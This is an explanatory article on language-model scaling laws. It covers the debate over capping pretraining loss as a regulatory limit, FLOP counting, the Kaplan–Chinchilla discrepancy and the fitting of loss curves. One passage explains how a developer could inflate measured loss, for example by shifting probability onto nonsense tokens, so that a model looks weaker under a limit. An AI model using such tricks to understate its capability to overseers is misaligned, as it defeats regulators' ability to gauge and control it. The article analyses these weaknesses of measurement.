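Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning.

His evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are conventional chatbots, while o1 and o3 are early reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the losses and Anthropic's index scores below, and the last column adds Epoch AI's public scores with 90% intervals.

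| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (124–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 (135–139) |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changes but the capability index rises by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The mismatch is milder among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

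Anthropic's index adapts Epoch AI's code and uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. But the public scores put the four models in the same order, and the intervals for o3 and GPT-4.5 are far from overlapping, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. It doesn't depend on a lucky choice of models either. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, while Epoch's public index scores them at 126 and 153.

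The same table contains some support for Pachocki, though. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both predate the use of long reasoning in OpenAI's main chatbots, and between them the loss fell by 0.028 while the index rose by about 10 points. Lower loss seems to go with higher capability when post-training is roughly alike. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. That seems right, but some of the advantage of o1 and o3 comes from the extra computation they use while answering, so not all of the 22 points are a return on training.

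His second objection is that developers could manipulate the number through the training setup or the evaluation format. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but the first Z in the test text would have a probability of zero and make the loss infinite. A milder trick would be to multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over nonsense tokens. The model's preferred answers would stay the same, but its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

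An auditor with access to the model would catch that trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation, such as an odd tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token, where it may be unclear what counts as cheating. All these tricks make a model look weaker than it is, which a developer under a limit would want. A developer trying to impress investors would want the model to look stronger, and could lower its loss by training it on text that resembles the test.

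Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. He would rather track several things, including a capability index for finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He admits that his evidence is preliminary and circumstantial.

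The two positions are closer than some headlines suggested. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still think a limit on loss would be better than none. The two sides still disagree about how much of a model's capability comes from pretraining, which is at least partly an empirical question.

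### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), tried to put a number on it. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear equation:

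ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models with equal loss, was estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so improvement at fixed loss was 52% as fast as improvement overall (interval 35% to 75%). Two years of progress at 6.9 points a year, with no improvement in pretraining loss, would add about 14 points, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

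Ivanov also tested Ord's objection. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training cutoff, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. For open-weight models, at least, code seems to be a reasonable stand-in for text in general, although results agreed less closely across individual datasets than across the mixtures.

The equation explains 90% of the variation in ECI, which is a good fit, but it is based on only 19 models. The release date also reflects everything other than loss that improved over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at answer time and training data that resembles the benchmarks. The 52% is a rate estimated from all 19 models divided by a trend for record-setting models only, and these are somewhat different populations.

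Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, though he is unsure that it does. Developers facing such a limit would presumably move effort from pretraining to post-training, which would speed up progress at fixed loss. By his estimate, loss accounts for about half of the recent improvement in open-weight models, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed roughly the other half.

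### Where loss is the right measure

As with image classification, loss is the best metric for a scaling experiment on one family of models. For language models, it is measured on a fixed held-out text. Loss has no guessing floor, and a single text provides millions of measurements, compared with 164 from HumanEval. None of Kaplan's objections apply, because the researchers control the whole setup and have no reason to cheat. For comparisons between families, bits per byte would serve the same purpose if measured on a shared text that no model has trained on. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble such a text.

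Loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) notes how well loss still correlates with perceived performance, but stresses that it measures prediction and not success at tasks. Between GPT-4o and o3, that correlation failed completely. Performance on a similar task is a better guide to whether models will be able to do a particular job, and a capability index is better for general questions, though both have a noisier relation with compute.

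The losses OpenAI published can't show how much extra compute improves performance, because they come with dates but not FLOP counts. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. That plot would have to include only the compute used for pretraining, since the metric is pretraining loss. If a developer doubled its total training compute by adding reinforcement learning, pretraining loss would stay the same and the elasticity would appear to be zero.

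## Counting compute and collecting comparable training runs

A compute curve requires a FLOP count for every model on it, and the models must be similar enough to compare on a single curve. Mistakes on either point can change the slope. In the best-known case, Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues about how large a model to train on a given compute budget, mostly because of errors in counting FLOPs for small models and in tuning them.

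### Controlled sweeps and pooled models

In a controlled sweep, one team trains many models with the same recipe (architecture, data and training method) and varies only their size and the amount of training, so it can attribute differences in loss to compute. Sweeps are expensive, so they usually stay small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The whole project used about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half a percent of the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A forecaster who uses such a sweep has to extrapolate a long way, and the result strictly holds only for that recipe.

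An observational study pools models that developers have already published. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected 77 base models from 21 families. A family is one developer's models at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They estimated compute with the 6ND rule and combined standard benchmarks into a general capability score. Within each family that had comparable compute figures, the score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). This high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 21 families average fewer than four models each. The families also differed widely in how much capability they got from the same compute, so Ruan and colleagues did not put all the models on one compute curve.

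Fitting a single trend to training runs from different model families can overstate the benefit of compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that within any family, error falls by 10% for every tenfold increase in compute. An old family has errors of 50% at 10²¹ FLOP and 45% at 10²². A newer family with better data has errors of 31.5% at 10²² and 28.4% at 10²³. A straight line fitted to all four points on log-log axes has error falling by 25% per tenfold increase, because the newer models had both more compute and better data.

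Pooled models still have advantages. The analyst doesn't have to pay to train them, they cover far more compute than an academic sweep, and they include the models forecasters care about. They show how performance changed as developers spent more, but not how much of the change was due to the spending, unless the analyst makes further assumptions to correct for better methods.

### Three ways to run a sweep

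The most direct design is to train each of a fixed set of model sizes on several amounts of data. Hoffmann and colleagues used sizes from 70 million to 10 billion parameters and four training lengths for each, the longest 16 times the shortest. They smoothed and interpolated the loss curve of every run to get its loss at each level of compute it had passed through. They picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted power laws to the sizes and token counts of those runs.

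Training each model size once, for a long time, and recording the loss along the way takes less compute than training separate runs of different lengths, but it overestimates the loss that shorter runs would reach. The difference comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from near zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the end of the run, a phase known as decay. Halfway through a long run, most of the decay is still to come, so the loss is higher than if the run had been planned to stop there. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the points with the lowest loss for their compute all came from the last 15% of a run.

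An isoFLOP sweep fixes the compute instead and varies the model size, so that larger models get fewer tokens. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, ran one on language models whose units pass each other only on-off signals. Their results at a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP were as follows, with token counts worked out from the budget:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
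|---|---|---|
| 92 million | 7.5 billion | 3.487 |
| 139 million | 4.7 billion | 3.348 |
| 215 million | 2.8 billion | 3.298 |
| 376 million | 1.5 billion | 3.256 |
| 640 million | 0.9 billion | 3.302 |

The smallest model has too few parameters to benefit fully from its data, and the largest is trained on too little data. To find the best size, researchers fit a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and take its lowest point, here 349 million parameters. They repeat this at other budgets and plot the best sizes against compute on log-log axes, where the slope is the exponent for optimal model size. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Saunders and colleagues had only four, and their exponent of 0.56 would have been 0.54 with three budgets and 0.45 with two.

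The parabola is only an approximation. As Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the true curve is lopsided unless loss responds equally strongly to parameters and data. They simulated noise-free data from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula, with model sizes from a sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum. The resulting curve for the optimal number of tokens had exactly the right exponent, but its height was about 4% wrong on a logarithmic measure. Real sweeps are messier, since the sizes may not be centred on the optimum. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the parabola method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%, compared with fitting the whole loss surface at once.

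Czech and colleagues estimate that missing the best size by this much wastes only 6.5% of the training budget. Loss is almost the same across a fair range of sizes around the best one, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to know how loss falls with compute.

The third design, a ladder, trains one model per budget, using the ratio of tokens to parameters that earlier work found to be best. The usual choice is about 20 tokens per parameter, Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb. A ladder needs one run per budget instead of five or more, which leaves money to test the trend with a run at a larger budget. Saunders and colleagues trained one extra model at 10²⁰ FLOP, ten times their largest budget, and got a loss of 2.76, compared with the 2.74 they had predicted from their curve.

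A ladder that increases parameters and data in a fixed ratio can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. When these fits were used to predict runs with other ratios, the average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues'. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make it cheap to run, and a ladder of compute-optimal models may predict the loss of such a model badly.

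### Where FLOP counts go wrong

A counting error that multiplies every model's compute by the same factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. The harmful errors are those that change with scale or differ at random from model to model.

**Embedding parameters.** A language model has two large tables of parameters for its vocabulary. The embedding table turns each input token into a vector, and the output layer, or head, turns the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Looking up a vector takes almost no arithmetic, but the head uses as much compute per parameter as any other layer. Kaplan and colleagues left both tables out of N, and left the head's operations out of C. This lowers the count by 8% in Porian and colleagues' largest model and by 94% in their smallest, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens accounts for most of a tiny model's parameters.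 The effect grows with vocabulary size. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a vocabulary of 117,000 tokens and models that are up to five times larger with embeddings than without.

**Attention.** Language models use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with earlier ones in the passage. These comparisons have no parameters of their own, so 6ND misses them. They add about 6 × layers × width × passage length to the FLOP per token, where width is the length of the vector that represents a token. Since N is roughly 12 × layers × width², the extra cost as a fraction of 6N is

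passage length ÷ (12 × width)

The compute that 6ND leaves out equals 17% of the 6ND estimate for a model of width 1,024 reading passages of 2,048 tokens. For a model of width 8,192 trained entirely on passages of 128,000 tokens, it would be 130%, so 6ND would leave out more than half of the total compute.

The error from using 6ND is modest at the scales and passage lengths of the classic studies. Hoffmann and colleagues compared a full count with 6ND for six models and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Their full count for Gopher was 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 9% above the published figure they used as Chinchilla's budget. Full counts also vary. Porian and colleagues believe that Hoffmann and colleagues counted twice as much compute for attention as they should have, because they overlooked that a token is compared only with earlier tokens.

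**Sparse models.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. N in the 6ND rule should therefore be the number of parameters active for each token. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token, counting all of them would overstate its compute 20-fold. On a curve that mixes sparse and ordinary models, this error would make the sparse ones look much less efficient than they are.

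**Repeated data.** D counts the tokens a model processes, including repeats. Chinchilla's training covered its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but only about three quarters of its books. A second pass uses as much compute as the first but usually improves the model less, so two runs with the same N and D can end with different losses. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore treats dataset size and the number of tokens processed as separate variables. A few repeats seem to do little harm. Porian and colleagues cite earlier work in which four passes had only a marginal effect.

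**Image networks.** The 6ND rule fails badly for convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the 2010s, because they apply the same parameters at many positions in the picture. The right method is to take the operations in one forward pass, multiply by three to include the backward pass, and multiply again by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. Suppose a network has 25 million parameters and needs 4 billion multiply-adds per image. One multiply-add is two FLOP, so 90 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take

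3 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Applying 6ND with images in place of tokens would give a figure 160 times too low. Some papers report multiply-adds, so it is easy to forget that each one is two operations, which would halve the answer.

**Hardware time.** When a developer doesn't reveal the size of a model or its data, outsiders can estimate the compute from chip-time, peak speed and utilisation, as they do when starting from a dollar budget. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, works through ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that took roughly 2,500 days of time on V100 chips:

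2,500 × 86,400 s × (1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The utilisation of 0.3 is an assumption. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²². Uncertainty about the precision of the arithmetic can matter more, because chips run faster with less precise numbers. For the medical model MedBERT, it amounts to a factor of four. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its analysis of what drives compute growth, so most estimates from hardware time rely on a guess about utilisation.

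Regulators expect greater accuracy from developers, who have records that outsiders lack. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for general-purpose AI models cover both counting operations and estimating compute from hardware use. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that estimates must be accurate to within 30%.

Random errors in compute estimates flatten a fitted slope, because they spread the points along the compute axis without changing their performance. If the logarithm of true compute has variance s² and the errors in that logarithm have variance e², the slope is multiplied on average by s²/(s² + e²). Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with error bands of threefold, tenfold and 31-fold respectively. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one factor of ten and the errors are independent, the slope would be 8% too shallow with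 confident estimates, 27% with likely ones and 45% with speculative ones.

Epoch AI also estimates the compute of some models from their benchmark scores when the developers disclose little. It advises leaving these estimates out of any study of compute and benchmarks, because they are already based on an assumed relation between the two.

### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about model size

Both teams estimated how the best model size N grows with the compute budget C by fitting N ∝ C^a, where a is separate from γ, the exponent for loss. Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.50 with fixed model sizes, 0.49 with isoFLOP groups and 0.46 by fitting a formula for loss in terms of N and the amount of data D. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the exponent for data is 1 − a.

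| Growth in compute | Kaplan: model size | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann (a = 0.50): model size | Hoffmann: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold | 32-fold |

Following Kaplan and colleagues' advice, developers spent heavily on ever larger models and trained many of them on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations directly by training models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with 10²¹ FLOP each, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. Chinchilla then outperformed Gopher, which confirmed the result at full scale.

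Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so the learning rate barely decayed in short runs, which made them look worse than they should have. This explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues never showed that the schedule changed the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different cause without needing to train any large models. They started from the parameter counts of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which follow

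N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out embeddings. The cube root appears because vocabulary parameters grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest grow with the cube of the width if the model keeps its shape. The two parts are equal at about 10 million non-embedding parameters. Pearce and Song put this relation into Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, simulated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range (about 800 to 1.6 billion parameters), and counted size and compute as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used for the formula. They also trained five tiny models as a check, and got 0.49 with total parameters and 0.74 without embeddings.

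In Porian and colleagues' models, size grows 174-fold from smallest to largest if the head's parameters are counted and about 2,500-fold if they aren't, which is why leaving them out raises the exponent. If the best model size grew as C^0.50 with the head counted, leaving it out would raise the exponent to about 0.60. The omission also understates the compute that small models use, so they appear to be the best choice at low compute budgets where a larger model is better. This steepens the trend further.

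Porian and colleagues took the experimental route. They built a close imitation of Kaplan and colleagues' setup, reproduced the high exponent on two collections of web text, and then changed one thing at a time:

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the head | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
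| Also match decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they lowered with a correction for batch size, the amount of text processed per update.)

The warmup problem arose because Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models on small budgets, the ideal run would have ended before the warmup did, so these models needed extra tokens to get past it. That inflated the best number of tokens at low compute and made it appear to grow slowly as compute increased. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting each model's number of warmup tokens equal to its number of parameters.

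Tuning matters for a similar reason. With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models would get only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, and adjusted how much the optimiser smooths out noise between updates. Their final exponent matches Hoffmann and colleagues' even though the learning rate never decays, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the gap, based on learning rate decay, can't be the main one. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' use of runs that had not converged.

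It is less clear how much of the gap comes from counting and how much from training. Pearce and Song reproduce nearly all of it from counting alone, but counting accounts for less than half of it in Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections. The effects overlap, so the share of each depends on the order of the corrections, and the two teams started from different versions of Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. Saunders and colleagues' later sweep supports the importance of counting. The same runs gave exponents of 0.75 when no vocabulary parameters were counted, 0.62 when the head was included and 0.56 when all parameters were. All three studies used much less compute than Hoffmann and colleagues did, but the errors matter most at small scale, because in a large model the head is a negligible share of the compute and a fixed warmup is a small part of the run.

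The same mistakes affect the curve of loss against compute. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats per token at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest. A careless sweep therefore exaggerates the benefit of extra compute, because its small models are worse than they need to be. Leaving the head out of the compute count has the opposite effect, because it understates the compute of small models and stretches the curve along the compute axis. The two errors happened to almost cancel, so the loss curve from the flawed setup nearly overlaps the fully corrected one. A loss curve can thus look smooth and plausible even when the counting and tuning behind it are wrong.

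### A checklist for putting two runs on one curve

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, reports that many leave out details that others would need to reproduce them. Before putting two runs on the same curve, an analyst should try to find out the following:

- **Is the metric really the same?** The test data, tokenizer and scoring method should match. Even then, some models' numbers mean different things. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Researchers can usually calculate only a bound on the perplexity of such models, and the bound differs between types.
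- **Does C cover the same operations and stages of training?** Check the head, attention, active parameters, repeated data and multiply-adds. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that changing the compute formula alone changes both the fitted exponent and the fitted floor.
- **Where did the compute figure come from?** A count from the architecture and data is usually better than one from hardware time. Exclude any figure inferred from performance.
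- **Are the runs far enough apart?** If two models differ threefold in compute and each estimate could be off by a factor of three, their order on the axis may be wrong.
- **Did both models use the same recipe and similar data?** If not, the slope between them includes the effect of better methods.
- **Did someone tune each run for its own size?** Using identical settings for every model is not the same as treating them equally, as Kaplan and colleagues' warmup showed.
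- **Did each run finish its planned schedule?** A checkpoint from before the learning rate has decayed will usually have a higher loss than a finished run with the same compute.
- **How many tokens per parameter did each model get?** A compute-optimal model and one trained for cheap use can have the same C and different losses. They belong on a surface with separate axes for N and D, or on separate curves.

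## Fitting a curve to loss and compute

Once the training runs are comparable, an analyst has to choose an equation and estimate its constants. The graph can look fine even if either step is done wrong. The best-known fit in the field had faulty constants for two years before anyone publicly corrected them.

### The three standard forms

Of the 51 scaling papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting*, 45 fitted some kind of power law. The simplest version is the pure power law,

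L = aC^(−γ)

It has two constants and is easy to fit, but it lacks the floor that any loss on text must have. The second form adds one:

L = E + KC^(−γ)

Here E is the irreducible loss, and the power law applies only to the reducible loss, L − E. On log-log axes, L flattens out towards E, while L − E gives a straight line if the value of E is right. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recounts that OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase.

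The third form, from Hoffmann and colleagues, replaces compute with the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They interpret E as the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is partly random. They interpret A/N^α as the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β as the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. The equation covers any combination of N and D, so an analyst can fit it to every run in a sweep, including those that divide compute poorly between N and D. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier two-variable equation had no constant term like E, and it let the effects of N and D interact.

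### From two variables to a compute curve

To get a curve of loss against compute from the two-variable form, assume that the developer always splits compute in the best way. With C = 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N), so the reducible loss depends only on N:

R(N) = A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and increases the second. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

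−αA N^(−α−1) + βB (6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the split is best when 1% more parameters would reduce the loss by as much as 1% more data. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The last step is to put these back into the two loss terms:

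A/N^α = A G^(−α) (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

B/D^β = B G^β (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β))

Both terms fall with the same power of compute, so their sum does too. Along the compute-optimal path, the two-variable form therefore becomes a power law with a floor:

L = E + KC^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β. The compute exponent γ is always smaller than both α and β, because extra compute has to go towards both more parameters and more data. If α and β are equal, γ is half of either.

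### The Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Two of their three estimation methods, the lower envelope of the training curves and the isoFLOP parabolas, estimate only the best model size for each budget. For the third, they fitted the two-variable form to the final losses of all the runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

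The formula splits a model's predicted loss into its sources. With the unrounded constants, it gives the following for Gopher and Chinchilla:

| | Floor | From limited parameters | From limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |

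Gopher loses far more from its lack of data than it gains from its size.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants by minimising a penalty, called the Huber loss, on the difference between the logarithms of each run's predicted and observed loss. For a difference z, the penalty is z²/2 if |z| is at most δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise. They set δ to 0.001, so the penalty grows linearly once a prediction is more than about 0.1% off. This makes the fit much less sensitive to failed runs. With squared error, a run whose loss is 70% above the curve would count about 2,800 times as much as a run 1% above it, but with the Huber loss it counts only 56 times as much. Larger values of δ made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict the large ones badly.

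The penalty has many local minima, and L-BFGS, the standard optimiser they used, only moves downhill from where it starts. They therefore ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result. L-BFGS stops when progress becomes too slow, and this stopping rule caused problems.

### The replication

Hoffmann and colleagues did not publish their raw losses. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a scatter plot in Hoffmann's paper. They read model size and compute from the position of each dot, and loss from its colour to a precision of about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data per parameter and unusually high losses, then repeated the fit on the other 240.

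| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| γ = αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| K | 1,075 | 2,709 |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

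The last three rows follow from the constants above them. Ten times as much compute removes 30% of the reducible loss with the original exponent and 34% with the new one.

Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The main text gives β as 0.28, while comments in the paper's source files give 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The unrounded constants still fitted significantly worse than the new ones. One of the lead authors confirmed that this was because the team had averaged the penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but it made all the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped early.

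The same fault explains some very narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 from this method for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, compared with 0.462 to 0.534 from the isoFLOP method. They calculated it by refitting random subsets of the data, but the optimiser barely moved from its starting point each time. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs.

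The replication did not overturn the paper's main advice, and arguably strengthened it. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the faulty constants imply roughly 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two methods and with how Chinchilla was trained. The corrected constants give about 20 and, for Chinchilla's compute budget, a model almost identical to Chinchilla. The mistake did little harm at the time, because Hoffmann and colleagues had put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters and chosen the top of that range. It matters more to anyone who has since used the published constants to forecast loss.

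### How the floor and the exponent trade off

The two sets of constants give almost the same losses over most of the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, even though the constants look quite different. The table compares these losses along the compute-optimal path, together with those from a pure power law that has the same loss and nearly the same slope at 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Original (E = 1.693, γ = 0.155) | Replication (E = 1.817, γ = 0.178) | No floor (γ = 0.052) |
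|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.922 | 2.927 | 2.878 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.553 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| 10²¹ | 2.295 | 2.306 | 2.265 |
| 10²³ | 1.988 | 2.032 | 1.783 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.838 | 1.912 | 1.403 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.764 | 1.859 | 1.104 |

From 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, the two Chinchilla fits' predicted losses differ by at most about 0.01, which is the precision with which Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses. At 10²⁷ FLOP they differ by almost 0.1. Reaching a loss of 1.90 takes 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the original fit and 2.1 × 10²⁵ under the new one, or 21 times as much compute. A loss of 1.80 takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the original fit and is impossible under the new one.

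The reason is that runs over a limited range of compute mostly determine the curve's height and slope. The slope of loss against the natural logarithm of compute is −γ(L − E), so a higher floor can be offset by a larger exponent. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the original fit multiplies 0.155 by a reducible loss of 0.860 to get 0.133, and the new one multiplies 0.178 by 0.736 to get 0.131. Only the curvature separates them, and curvature is the hardest of the three to measure with noisy runs. (The full set of runs does favour the new fit, because it includes many models away from the compute-optimal path.)

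This also explains most of the apparent conflict between Chinchilla's exponent and the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found. Their exponent describes the total loss, whereas Chinchilla's describes only the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. A curve with no floor needs an exponent of 0.052 to match the height and slope of Chinchilla's curve at 10²⁰ FLOP. Pearce and Song roughly reconciled the two loss exponents with the same kind of simulation that they used for model size, this time also adjusting for the form of the equation. An exponent therefore means little unless its floor is given too.

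The ambiguity extends beyond Chinchilla. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for the most extreme curves that still fit a set of runs well. On synthetic data, they found two curves whose fitting loss (the average penalty that the fit minimises) was within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed 74.6-fold. They also searched four real sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3, for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. The compute estimates from these curves differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold.

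Those are extremes, and a forecaster should not treat every curve in the range as equally likely. Part of the spread on the real data comes from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting loss was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a 1% tolerance is strict by ordinary statistical standards. With squared errors and Gaussian noise, a conventional 95% confidence region for five constants would include fits up to about 5% worse than the best one with 240 runs, and up to about 50% worse with 30. Most of the papers in *(Mis)Fitting* that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50 per fit.

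### Getting the optimiser to the bottom

Early stopping is easy to miss because the optimiser still returns plausible constants. In one noise-free simulation, Czech and colleagues found that the fitting loss curved about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its flattest. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B, so an optimiser could find the exponents, make little further progress and stop before A and B were right.

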